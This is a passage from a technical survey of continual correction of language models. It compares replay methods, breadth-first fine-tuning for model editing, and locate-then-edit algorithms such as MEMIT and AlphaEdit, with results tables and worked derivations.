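| No replay | 9.3 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Random replay | 5.8 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Maximally interfered replay | 5.0 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Replay of forecast examples | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Replay of examples actually forgotten | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

These losses are relative to BART0's initial accuracy of 50.5% on the upstream examples, so a 9.3% loss lowers its accuracy by 4.7 percentage points and a 1.6% loss lowers it by 0.8. Replay did not interfere with the corrections. BART0's final edit success was 90.4% without replay and 91.7% with replay of forecast examples. Maximally interfered replay was little better than random replay, probably because a small pool of candidates contains few of the rare examples that a correction breaks.

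As the stream went on, the forecaster's recall (the share of actual failures that it predicted) fell, while its precision (the share of its predicted failures that really happened) stayed fairly steady. It had learned from single corrections to the original model, but late in the stream the model had been corrected many times and had forgotten more. On a longer stream with FLAN-T5-Large, the forecaster's F1 score fell from 40.0 after 10 corrections to 12.4 after 200. Keeping the predictions from earlier corrections raised the score after 200 corrections to 23.4, which is still low.

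Replaying more examples chosen at random can work as well as better forecasts. On FLAN-T5-Large, replaying five times as many random examples per correction reduced the loss to 0.04%, lower than forecasting did with the smaller number of examples. Forecasting makes the most sense when replay takes a lot of compute.

Jin and Ren later applied the idea to whole fine-tuning tasks and to models with up to 7 billion parameters. They measured how much a new task damaged the model's performance on 30 upstream examples, then estimated the damage on the rest from a record of the damage earlier tasks had done. Recommendation systems use the same technique to predict someone's film ratings from a few known ones. Compared with random replay, replaying the examples with the highest predicted damage produced a statistically significant reduction in forgetting on other upstream text. It did not significantly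 improve scores on general benchmarks, so the practical benefit remains uncertain.

### Replay in large language models

Replay is easier to scale than many alternatives. *MSSR* (2026) notes that weight penalties require reliable importance estimates for billions of weights and that separate modules complicate deployment, whereas replay changes only the training data. Recent experiments on large models support replay, but most of them teach a model a new task or language instead of correcting a stream of errors.

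In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to train Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each training run used 1,000 examples of a single task, such as simplifying text or writing headlines. They had no access to Qwen's training data, so they replayed passages from OpenWebText. Some runs also had a KL penalty on changes to the model's predictions for the new task's inputs. The table gives averages over five tasks and four model sizes, in points on a 100-point scale.

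| | Loss on six general benchmarks | Gain on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| One replayed passage per new example | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Seven replayed passages per new example | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| Light KL penalty, no replay | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Light KL penalty, one replayed passage | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| KL penalty ten times stronger, one replayed passage | −0.1 | 1.5 |

Even a rough substitute for the training data prevented about two-thirds of the loss, and adding more of it helped little. Combining replay with a light penalty worked better than either alone, as Lin and colleagues had found with a different penalty on a much smaller model. The stronger penalty eliminated forgetting but removed much of the gain on the new task.

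Larger models lost more in this experiment. Without replay, the 14-billion-parameter model fell by 20.9 points and ended slightly below the untouched 1.5-billion-parameter model. This conflicts with some earlier work, which found that larger models forget less, so developers can't rely on size to protect a model during fine-tuning.

If replay makes up a fraction r of each batch, training on the same amount of new data takes 1/(1 − r) times as much computation as training without replay. That is 1.33 times as much when replay makes up a quarter of each batch, and twice as much when it makes up half.

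Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, examined whether replay is a good use of computation. They trained models with 99 million to 6 billion parameters on English, then French, then German, using 100 billion tokens of each. Replaying old text in a quarter of each batch improved results more than using the same computation on a larger model. Raising the share from a quarter to a half reduced forgetting further, but a larger model was then a better use of the extra computation.

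Adding a technique called Reptile to replay reduced forgetting further at every model size, with little extra computation. After every 500 batches, Reptile keeps only a tenth of the change made to the weights over those batches. This encourages updates that help with several batches at once.

Replay adds relatively more compute when corrections are short. Each passage that Riemer and colleagues replayed filled the model's 512-token training window. Pairing one such passage with a 50-token edit would take about 11 times as much compute as training on the edit alone, rather than twice as much. Even so, training on the 10,000 edits in the earlier example would grow only from 15 million to about 170 million tokens.

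Replay can also help a model learn the new material, so spending part of each update on old examples doesn't necessarily reduce plasticity. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama models with and without general text mixed into the training data. Replay improved success at navigating websites by up to 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. In controlled experiments with smaller models, replay helped most when pretraining had included little or none of the new kind of data. On a small scale, Lin and colleagues also found that frequent random replay raised accuracy on new questions as well as old ones.

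### Generating the examples to replay

A language model can generate text that resembles its training data, even when that data is unavailable. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, gave a model a few examples of an earlier task and had it write similar ones. They then refined the answers and selected some of the results for replay. The method still requires a few real or handwritten examples.

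In *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ding and Wang (2025) worked without earlier examples. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model continued by writing a plausible request. They collected 100,000 requests this way. Three models, including GPT-4, each wrote three answers to every request, and all three then scored the nine answers to find the best.

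Ding and Wang then fine-tuned Llama on a mixture of 17% medical questions and 83% replay data. Its average score on four general benchmarks was 39.0% before training and 39.2% after. When the replay data came from public instruction datasets instead, the average fell to between 35.9% and 38.8%.

Most of the procedure may be unnecessary. When Llama wrote a single answer to each of its own requests, with no scoring, the average was 38.8%, level with the best public dataset. The comparison also doesn't include a model trained only on the medical questions, so it doesn't show how much forgetting the replay prevented. With 83% replay, training takes nearly six times as much compute as training on the new data alone, plus the compute needed to generate and score 900,000 answers.

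Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, used a simpler procedure. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that begins a document, and it produced varied text, including the start of a medical paper, a piece about Cinderella and some Python code. They then trained the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, with the loss

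L = L_new + λ D_KL(p_old ‖ p_new)

The second term is the KL divergence between the original and current models' predictions on the replayed text. Suppose the original model gives 70% to one next word and 30% to another. Ordinary replay trains on whichever word appears in the text, while the KL term keeps the probabilities close to 70% and 30%. On text sampled from the original model, the two have the same effect on average, but the KL term gives a less noisy training signal.

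This almost entirely prevented forgetting on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge. Text from the training data of OLMo 3, a different model, worked equally well with the KL term. But with ordinary next-token training on the OLMo text, the model forgot more than with no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that the model then had to learn unfamiliar text as well as Verilog. Riemer and colleagues got better results from ordinary training on substitute text, so its effect probably depends on how closely the text matches what the model already knows.

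The two groups also disagree about generated replay. Riemer and colleagues found the generated examples too similar to one another to make a meaningful difference. The KL term or differences in how each group sampled the text could explain the disagreement. Developers would be wise to check that generated text is varied before relying on it.

Replay also needs spare capacity in the model. Marek and colleagues trained a 6-million-parameter model on 17,000 tokens per parameter, mostly in English, and then on Spanish. However strongly they weighted the replay term, the model could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same size first trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without losing its English. Most of their experiments used a single new task and models with 46 million parameters or fewer. In the experiment closest to a stream of updates, a 2-million-parameter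 model learned four simple number tasks in turn. Before each new task, they sampled examples of the earlier tasks from the current model, and it forgot none of those tasks.

Developers of large models already combine these sources. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes further training of Nemotron 3 Super, an open model whose post-training data is public. The training mixture included some of that data, along with conversations and reasoning generated by the unmodified model. Developers can aim generated text at the abilities they most want to preserve, which makes it useful even when the original data is available.

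Replay can work against an edit, because both the original training data and text generated by the uncorrected model can contain the answer that the edit is meant to replace. This risk does not arise when a model simply learns a new task. If the model wrongly gives "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia, replaying its own text about the country could reinforce the mistake. A random sample will seldom include such a passage. Maximally interfered replay is more likely to select one if it is among the candidates, because a successful correction sharply raises the loss on text that states the old answer. Developers who choose replay examples by how much an update raises their loss would therefore need to remove those that state the old answer.

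## One correction at a time or repeated passes over all of them

Replay usually adds a few earlier examples to each update. Developers could instead put every earlier edit back into training and cycle through the whole collection until the model fits all of them. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning looked weak at model editing mainly because researchers had not used it this way. The code from earlier studies trained the model on one edit until it had memorised the answer, then moved on to the next and never came back. Yang and colleagues call this depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, going through the whole dataset in small batches, then shuffling it and repeating, usually many times.

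### Why the order of training matters

In the two-weight model, x₁ = (1, 0) should give 1 and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8) should give 0. With a suitable step size, a single gradient step fits either correction exactly. Suppose there is time for six steps. Depth-first training takes three steps on x₁ and then three on x₂. Only the first step on each has any effect, because the gradient is zero once the output is right, and the output for x₁ ends up 0.36 too low. Breadth-first training alternates between the two corrections, so the same six steps make three passes over both:

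| Passes over both corrections | Weights | Error on x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.36 |
| 2 | (0.87, −0.65) | 0.13 |
| 3 | (0.95, −0.72) | 0.047 |

The weights approach (1, −0.75), which satisfies both corrections. Each pass multiplies the error by 0.36, the square of the overlap between the inputs. With an overlap of 0.99, each pass would remove only 2% of the error, and getting it below 0.05 would take about 150 passes. Repeated passes can therefore slowly teach a model different answers to two questions that look almost identical.

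After a language model has learned an edit, extra training steps on it keep changing the weights, because the loss keeps falling as the probability of the answer approaches 1. Yang and colleagues think this over-optimisation adds to the interference between edits.

To test the effect of order alone, they made 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in both orders, training on one example at a time in each. They used four existing fine-tuning methods: FT-L, FT-M, and two variants of LoRA, AdaLoRA and RoseLoRA. FT-L differs from FT-M mainly in training on only the last token of the answer. The unedited model's general capability was 57.3%.

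| Score (%) | Edit success, depth-first | Edit success, breadth-first | Generalisation, depth-first | Generalisation, breadth-first | General capability, depth-first | General capability, breadth-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 75.3 | 99.7 | 67.2 | 91.8 | 28.3 | 39.3 |
| AdaLoRA | 3.8 | 90.5 | 3.3 | 69.7 | 44.8 | 49.9 |
| FT-L | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 15.0 | 23.5 |
| RoseLoRA | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 57.1 | 57.4 |

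FT-M and AdaLoRA improved greatly. The results were similar on CounterFact and with two other models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Breadth-first training raised FT-M's edit success from between 41% and 80% to at least 99.7% every time. FT-L barely improved because its training signal is too narrow to teach the model a whole answer. RoseLoRA also barely improved, because it lets so few parameters change that the model hardly learns anything, which also explains why it does so little damage.

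Yang and colleagues then divided the 1,000 edits into five groups of 200 to see which ones FT-M lost. After depth-first training, edit success was 51% for the first group, then 71%, 76% and 86%, and 96% for the most recent, because the model had learned the early edits and later overwritten them. After five breadth-first passes, edit success was between 97% and 99% for every group.

*Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in a model that handles both images and text. After a sequence of edits, three fine-tuning methods scored considerably higher on the latest quarter of the edits than on the earliest quarter. The memory-based method WISE did about equally badly on both, so forgetting does not explain its low score.

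### Batch size and the choice of layer

Changing the order did much less for general capability. FT-M still left Llama at 39.3%, and its capability score on Mistral for the ZsRE edits fell slightly, from 18.1% to 15.6%. Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining damage to training on one example at a time. The gradient from a single edit depends heavily on the details of that edit, so successive steps move the weights in erratic directions. If the variations are independent, averaging the gradients of 100 edits reduces this random variation about tenfold.

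They tested this by increasing the batch size while keeping the breadth-first order. FT-M's general capability rose substantially and overtook AdaLoRA's, which improved only modestly because its low-rank updates were already restrained. Steadier gradients may not fully explain the gain, since larger batches also mean fewer updates. One pass over 1,000 edits takes 1,000 updates with a batch size of 1 but only ten with a batch size of 100, so the weights may have moved less.

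Larger batches slightly reduced generalisation, especially with AdaLoRA. Yang and colleagues suggest adding reworded versions of each edit to the training data, because it otherwise contains only one wording of each fact.

Yang and colleagues next looked for the best part of the model to train. Each layer of a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, contains an attention module, which combines information from different tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The MLP's up-projection matrix expands the token's internal representation, and its down-projection matrix shrinks it back. For each of Llama's 32 layers, they separately trained the entire layer, the attention module, the MLP, the up-projection and the down-projection, for a total of 160 trials, each using the same 1,000 ZsRE edits.

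Almost every location gave near-perfect edit success. This weakens the case for locate-then-edit methods, which assume that an editor must first find where the model stores a fact. The location did affect the other scores:

- Generalisation was highest in early layers, around layers 3 to 8, with a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. Training a whole layer or a whole MLP generalised better than training one matrix.
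- General capability held up best when training changed only the up-projection or down-projection, particularly in later layers.

Yang and colleagues prioritised general capability when choosing where to train, since extra training data can improve generalisation. They chose the down-projection matrix in layer 22 for Llama and layer 6 for Qwen, and all of layer 23 for Mistral. Their method, LocFT-BF (localised fine-tuning with a breadth-first pipeline), trains only the chosen location, using mini-batches and repeated passes over all the edits. In Llama, the chosen matrix has about 59 million weights, or 0.7% of the model.

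Restricting training to one location matters more for some models than others. When the researchers trained all of Llama's weights on 3,000 ZsRE edits, generalisation was 87.6%, but general capability fell to 40.4%. LocFT-BF, implemented in the same software library, had 79.1% generalisation and 56.0% capability. They conclude that full fine-tuning is too destructive for continuous editing. Yet Qwen's capability was 59.1% after full fine-tuning on ZsRE, up slightly from 58.5%, and on CounterFact it fell only to 53.5%.

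### Larger sets of edits and larger models

Yang and colleagues compared LocFT-BF with six specialised editors, using 3,000 edits, three models and three datasets. LocFT-BF had the highest edit success in all nine model-dataset combinations, with an average lead of 33.7 percentage points over the next best editor. On Llama with ZsRE, it scored 99.0% under the WILD protocol, compared with 66.7% for RLEdit and 64.5% for AlphaEdit. General capability after editing was 57.0%, almost the same as before. LocFT-BF took an average of 0.27 seconds per edit, while AlphaEdit took more than 12.

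Generalisation was less consistent, at only 33.2% for Llama and 11.8% for Qwen on CounterFact. AlphaEdit and MEMIT train on prompts with irrelevant text in front, like the ones in this test. When LocFT-BF did the same, with five random prefixes per edit, its generalisation rose to 50.9% and 44.9%, above both other methods. Implementation details also matter, as the library version, which averages the loss over tokens instead of over examples, reached 71.5% on Llama without added prefixes.

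The largest experiment made 100,000 ZsRE edits to Qwen2.5-72B. Searching every layer of such a large model would have taken too much compute, so Yang and colleagues edited the twentieth of its 80 layers, which is at the same relative depth as the best layer in Qwen2.5-7B, the seventh of 28. Edit success, measured on the original questions, was 99.8%, while generalisation, measured on reworded questions, was 57.6%. General capability fell from 64.8% to 62.5%. They tested RLEdit and UltraEdit on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, and the models edited with these methods lost general capability sharply beyond 20,000 edits.

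### What other researchers found

Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, reran LocFT-BF with the original code and published settings and confirmed its high edit success. They also measured locality, which Yang and colleagues had replaced with general capability. They defined it as the share of predicted tokens on unrelated prompts that stayed the same. The table gives their results for LocFT-BF and their own method, KLOD, on 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. All measures except capability used teacher forcing.

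| Score (%) | CounterFact, LocFT-BF | CounterFact, KLOD | ZsRE, LocFT-BF | ZsRE, KLOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Generalisation | 55.8 | 47.4 | 89.2 | 86.9 |
| Locality | 1.9 | 44.8 | 51.2 | 86.5 |
| General capability (62.1 before editing) | 41.9 | 60.8 | 62.1 | 61.4 |

After the CounterFact edits, LocFT-BF had changed almost every prediction on the unrelated prompts. Repeating the training with three random seeds gave the same result. General capability also fell by 20 points, which conflicts with the original study's report of almost no loss for the same model and dataset. On ZsRE, general capability was intact even though nearly half of the unrelated predictions had changed, so a good capability score doesn't guarantee good locality.

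Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) had already encountered the locality problem in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, where they fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, jointly on 10,000 CounterFact edits. Calculating the loss only on the answer, as FT-M does, gave 34.7% locality. Adding 15 versions of each edit with random text in front raised generalisation from 62.1% to 92.5% but locality only to 38.0%. Locality reached 72.0% when they also added 20 random facts per edit that should stay unchanged. Their overall score, the harmonic mean of edit success, generalisation and locality, was then slightly higher than MEMIT's (86.5 against 85.8). Training only layers 3 to 5 raised the score to 91.1.

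The additions made the training set 36 times as large as the list of edits. They also made the model's writing much less varied until Gangadhar and Stratos included some ordinary Wikipedia text in the training data. Their locality figures use CounterFact's original scoring, so they are not comparable with Jeong's.

KLOD keeps the breadth-first training but changes the loss. The usual loss rewards any increase in the probability p of the required token, however high p already is, and it doesn't control what happens to the relative probabilities of the other tokens. KLOD uses

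max(0, log(0.85/0.15) − log(p/(1 − p))) + 0.6 D_other + 1.2 D_prompt

The first term becomes zero once p reaches 85%. D_other is the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities of all the other tokens, with each set rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the model originally gives "Paris" ten times the probability of "Lyon" and the edit changes the answer to "Rome". KLOD penalizes changes to that ten-to-one ratio as both probabilities shrink. D_prompt penalizes changes to the model's predictions within the prompt.

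On CounterFact, stopping at 85% without the other two terms gave a locality of only 2.0%. The full method reached 44.8%, which fell to 9.2% after removing only D_other and to 41.3% after removing only D_prompt. Even the full method changed more than half of the unrelated predictions, and it generalised less well than LocFT-BF on Llama.

Ikram and colleagues, who developed CrispEdit, got much lower edit success from LocFT-BF. After 3,000 ZsRE edits to Llama, it scored 99.1% with teacher forcing, but with free generation it scored 69.5% when the prompt included an instruction to answer the question and 25.2% without one. General capability was largely intact. The lower scores may be because Ikram's group took their baselines from a standard editing library, which may have omitted the end-of-sequence token.

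With 10,000 edits, the two free-generation scores fell to 53.5% and 11.5%. Ikram and colleagues conclude that a single layer lacks the capacity for so many edits. Yang's results with 100,000 edits are evidence against a fixed limit of this kind, as is Jeong's experiment with 150,000, in which edit success with teacher forcing was still around 90%. The number of passes or other training settings could instead explain the drop in free-generation scores. However, LocFT-BF's locality had fallen to roughly 30% in Jeong's experiment.

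### Whether the edits can still arrive in sequence

Repeated passes require a collection of edits to pass over. At update t, breadth-first training minimises

L_t(θ) = −Σ_{(x, y) ∈ E_1 ∪ … ∪ E_t} log p_θ(y | x)

where plain sequential fine-tuning would use E_t alone. This amounts to replaying every past edit, without any upstream data. In the main experiments, however, LocFT-BF had all the edits from the start and fitted them jointly, which is batch editing. Jeong and colleagues say explicitly that this is not online sequential optimisation. In their tests, AlphaEdit and UltraEdit worked through the same edits in successive batches of 100, so part of LocFT-BF's lead comes from having an easier problem.

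Yang and colleagues reply that real edits rarely arrive strictly one at a time, and that breadth-first training can handle a sequence of them. Developers who need immediate corrections can add each new edit to the collection and fine-tune again on all of it. Those who can wait can collect new edits in a buffer and retrain when it is full. Yang and colleagues consider both options practical because fine-tuning is fast and there are very few edits compared with the pretraining data.

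The cost depends on how often developers retrain. If N edits arrive and each update waits for b new ones, a single pass at every update adds up to

N(N + b) / 2b

examples. The table below converts this into time using the 0.27 seconds per edit that LocFT-BF took on Llama. It assumes that each update uses the full number of passes and that training time grows in proportion to the number of edits.

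| Edits | New edits per update | Updates | Examples, with one pass per update | Estimated total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 500,500 | 38 hours |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 5,500 | 25 minutes |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 50,050,000 | 156 days |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 550,000 | 41 hours |

The reply is convincing for a few thousand edits. Even retraining after every one of 1,000 corrections would take less than two days in total, spread over the period in which the errors arrived. But for a given buffer size, the total time grows roughly with the square of the number of edits, so a long-running service would have to retrain less often or revisit only some of its old edits, as selective replay does. The library version took about 0.04 seconds per edit, which would reduce the 156 days to about 23. Starting each update from the current model might also save time, because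 that model already fits most of the old edits and may need fewer passes.

Buffering also delays corrections. If users report 20 errors a day, a buffer of 100 takes five days to fill, and the first reported error goes uncorrected for all five. This delay would lower cumulative success but would not show up in edit success at the end of the sequence.

Developers can't replace repeated passes over all the corrections with training on each buffer alone. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 20,000 edits, 100 at a time, without returning to earlier ones, performance fell rapidly, often to almost zero. Mini-batches make each update less erratic, but they don't stop later updates from overwriting earlier ones.

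Storing the edits takes little space, since 100,000 edits of 50 tokens each total 5 million tokens. Privacy may be a bigger obstacle. Ikram and colleagues point out that keeping every past edit can be unacceptable when the data is sensitive, as it might be if corrections came from users' medical or legal questions.

A model also may not have to revisit old edits to retain them. CrispEdit-Seq trains on 100 edits at a time and never returns to them. In the same ZsRE tests, it still scored slightly higher than LocFT-BF with the instruction in the prompt and almost three times as high without it, although LocFT-BF had all 3,000 edits available throughout. CrispEdit-Seq does make repeated passes within each group of 100, so its success doesn't support training on single edits to convergence. It shows that protecting the directions that matter to earlier edits can replace retraining on them. Some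 locate-then-edit methods, such as the one in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, go further and use recursive updates that match a joint update without storing the edits.

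## Sequential updates that match a joint update

Locate-then-edit methods treat part of a language model as a linear store of facts and calculate a change to it directly, instead of training the weights by gradient descent. In these methods, the best weights for a set of corrections depend on those corrections only through two sums. Developers can add each correction to the sums as it arrives and, under certain conditions, get the same weights as fitting all the corrections at once.

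### Feed-forward layers as key-value stores

The MLP in each transformer layer, which researchers also call a feed-forward layer, turns a token's internal representation x into

W φ(W_in x)

where W_in is the up-projection matrix, W is the down-projection matrix and φ is a simple function that acts on each number separately. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) points out that this is almost the same calculation as looking something up in a key-value memory. Each row of W_in is a key, and the better it matches x, the larger its coefficient. Each column of W is the value stored under that key, and the output is the sum of all the values, weighted by their coefficients. The paper conjectures that a key responds to a particular pattern in the text and that its value favours the words likely to come next. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as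 Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same formula and notes that a layer typically has four times as many keys as x has numbers.

In model editing, "key" and "value" have slightly different meanings. The key k is the whole list of coefficients that enters W, and the value v = Wk is the whole output, so each input has one key and one value. In Llama-3-8B, a key has 14,336 numbers and a value has 4,096. Changing a fact means changing W so that the fact's key produces a different value.

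MEMIT, the editor introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, would turn the correction about Namibia's capital into a key-value pair in two steps:

1. Run the model on several short texts that end in "Namibia", and average the lists of coefficients that enter W at the last token of the name. This average is k.
2. Use gradient descent to find a change in the model's internal representation at that token that makes "Windhoek" a likely answer to a prompt about the capital. This gives the target v. No weights change in this step.

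The key depends only on the subject's name, so corrections to Namibia's capital and its president have nearly the same key but separately calculated values. A linear store can't return both values for one key, and a least-squares fit returns something between them. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, by Liu and colleagues, lists multiple edits to the same subject as one of the unsolved problems for this type of editor.

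### MEMIT's joint fit

Suppose there are u edits. Let K be the matrix whose columns are their keys, V the matrix of their target values, W₀ the original weights and Δ the change to them. MEMIT chooses the Δ that minimises

‖(W₀ + Δ)K − V‖² + λ × (average of ‖Δk‖² over keys from ordinary text)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The first term measures how far the edited layer is from producing the target values. The second measures how much the edit changes the layer's output for ordinary text, and λ is the preservation weight. Setting the derivative to zero gives an exact solution:

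Δ = RKᵀ(KKᵀ + λC)⁻¹, with R = V − W₀K

R is the residual, the gap between the target values and what the original weights produce. C is the average of kkᵀ over the ordinary keys, so it is largest along the directions most common in ordinary text. RKᵀ is the direction of a plain gradient step on the edits, and multiplying by the inverse matrix turns that step away from the directions common in ordinary text. A typical value of λ is 15,000, which gives ordinary text the same weight as 15,000 average keys. Computing C requires only a sample of text, not the original training data.

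MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers, because smaller changes tend to do less damage. In GPT-J it uses layers 3 to 8. Layer 3 makes a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 makes the rest. Changing one layer alters the keys that reach the next, so MEMIT recalculates them after each step.

ROME, its predecessor, has the same two aims. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the new pair to fit exactly, while MEMIT only minimises the error, which gives a simple formula for a whole batch. Editing in a batch made a big difference in the original experiments. After 10,000 ZsRE edits to GPT-J, MEMIT's edit success was 96.7%, and accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, compared with 27.0% before editing. ROME made the same edits one after another and scored 21.0% on edit success and 0.9% on unrelated facts.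 Even ordinary fine-tuning on all the edits together reached 69.6% edit success.

Using MEMIT repeatedly doesn't solve ROME's problem. Liu and colleagues cite 2024 studies in which long sequences of such edits drove edit success, generalisation and locality towards zero and eroded the models' basic grasp of language. A possible reason is that MEMIT's formula for each new update protects ordinary text through C but has no term for earlier edits.

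### AlphaEdit and its relation to CrispEdit

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the preservation penalty with a constraint. If K₀ holds the keys to preserve, the method allows only changes Δ for which ΔK₀ = 0, so the layer's output for those keys stays exactly the same. To find these changes, it computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ and builds a projection P onto the null space, which is spanned by the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero. Multiplying any update by P removes the parts that would affect a preserved key.

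In the two-weight model, preserving x₁ leaves only the second weight free to change, so AlphaEdit reaches (1, −0.75), as EWC did.

A language model leaves far fewer directions free for editing. Fang and colleagues take the keys to be preserved from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. Each key has 14,336 numbers, so that many keys will normally cover every direction, and an exact null space would leave nothing to edit. AlphaEdit therefore treats eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero. This makes the protection approximate, and it may be very weak, since switching off the default projection hardly changed the results in the FisherEdit experiments.

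For a sequence of edits, AlphaEdit also penalizes changes to the outputs for earlier edits' keys, K_p. The update is

RKᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + KKᵀP + I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and comes from an ordinary penalty on the size of the update. After 2,000 sequential ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, edit success was 94.5% with AlphaEdit, 34.6% with MEMIT and 2.0% with ROME. On CounterFact, the scores were 98.9%, 65.7% and 64.4%. Under CounterFact's original scoring, random choices between the two answers would score 50%. AlphaEdit did not prevent all damage. Locality on CounterFact fell from 89.5% to 67.9%.

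Ikram and colleagues prove that AlphaEdit's constraint is stricter than that of CrispEdit, which protects the directions in which the model's loss curves most. For a single layer, every weight change in AlphaEdit's exact null space is also in CrispEdit's null space. If a weight change Δ satisfies Δk = 0 for every preserved key k, the layer's outputs for those keys stay the same, so the model's predictions do too, and the curvature in that direction is zero. CrispEdit also permits some changes that AlphaEdit forbids, namely those that alter a layer's output in ways that later layers ignore.

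The proof applies to exact null spaces. In practice, both methods use thresholds, and a loose threshold in AlphaEdit can permit changes that a strict one in CrispEdit would block. The proof therefore shows that CrispEdit's measure of damage is less restrictive, but not that AlphaEdit always restricts edits more when run with a threshold.

### A recursion that reproduces the joint fit

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues showed how to make MEMIT's edits one at a time and obtain the same weights as a joint fit after every edit. Let k_i and v_i be the key and target value of edit i, and let r_i = v_i − W₀k_i be its residual on the original weights. The method keeps two matrices:

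A_t = λC + Σ_{i≤t} k_i k_iᵀ

B_t = Σ_{i≤t} r_i k_iᵀ

MEMIT's solution for the first t edits is Δ_t = B_tA_t⁻¹, or equivalently Δ_tA_t = B_t. The next edit, with key k and residual r, adds kkᵀ to A and rkᵀ to B. The new solution must satisfy

Δ_{t+1}A_{t+1} = B_t + rkᵀ = Δ_tA_t + rkᵀ

Replacing A_t with A_{t+1} − kkᵀ gives

Δ_{t+1}A_{t+1} = Δ_tA_{t+1} + (r − Δ_tk)kᵀ

and multiplying by the inverse of A_{t+1} gives the recursion:

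Δ_{t+1} = Δ_t + (r − Δ_tk)kᵀA_{t+1}⁻¹

The term in brackets is the current weights' error on the new edit, because r − Δ_tk = v − (W₀ + Δ_t)k. The recursion multiplies this error by a step that avoids directions important to ordinary text or to any earlier edit. A and B stay the same size no matter how many edits arrive, and the method doesn't need to revisit earlier edits.

The two-weight model shows the recursion at work. Its weights start at zero, and taking C as the identity matrix treats both weights as equally important to ordinary inputs. The first correction, that x₁ should give 1, leads to the weights (1/(1 + λ), 0). After the second, that x₂ should give 0, they are

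(0.64 + λ, −0.48) / (0.64 + 2λ + λ²)

| Preservation weight λ | Weights after both corrections | Output for x₁ (should be 1) | Output for x₂ (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.45, −0.13) | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | (0.87, −0.56) | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | (0.98, −0.73) | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| approaching 0 | (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 |

As λ approaches zero, the recursion's result approaches (1, −0.75), the joint solution that plain gradient descent did not reach. The recursion takes one step per correction, whereas breadth-first training needed several passes over both corrections. The formula fails at λ = 0 because A has no inverse after a single edit.

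Liu and colleagues describe existing sequential editors as incomplete versions of this recursion. A history-regularised editor, such as AlphaEdit, includes the earlier keys in A but leaves out the term Δ_tk. A history-agnostic editor, such as repeated MEMIT, leaves out both.

This account depends on which weights the editor uses to measure the residual. If it uses the original weights, leaving out Δ_tk is a serious mistake. In the two-weight model, the original output for x₂ is already 0, so the editor would make no second correction, even though the current output is 0.6. If it uses the current weights, the residual already includes the missing term. A history-agnostic editor then ends near (0.64, −0.48), as plain gradient descent does, while a history-regularised one reproduces the joint fit exactly. AlphaEdit's published formula can be read as using the current weights.

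The algebra alone therefore doesn't explain why history-regularised editors fail on long sequences. Another possible cause is that the pairs go out of date. Liu's group calculate every key and residual with the original model. An editor that calculates them with the current model adds up keys from many versions of it, and the early keys may no longer match those the model now produces.

When a new correction replaces an old one, a joint fit produces a compromise between the two answers, as replay from an outdated memory does. Developers could first subtract the old edit's contributions from A and B, but only if they had kept its key and residual. MEMIT's original formulation avoids the problem by assuming that no two edits conflict, which is reasonable for a batch but not for years of corrections.

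### How fast the weights can grow

Liu and colleagues also derive upper bounds on the Frobenius norm of the edited weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. C_k and C_r are the maximum lengths of the keys and residuals, and s is the smallest eigenvalue of λC. The constant α is a lower bound on how strongly the keys cover every direction on average.

| Type of update | Most that the norm can grow after t edits |
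|---|---|
| History-agnostic | C_r t / (2√s) |
| History-regularised | (C_rC_k/α)(1 + log t) |
| Batch-equivalent | C_rC_k/α |

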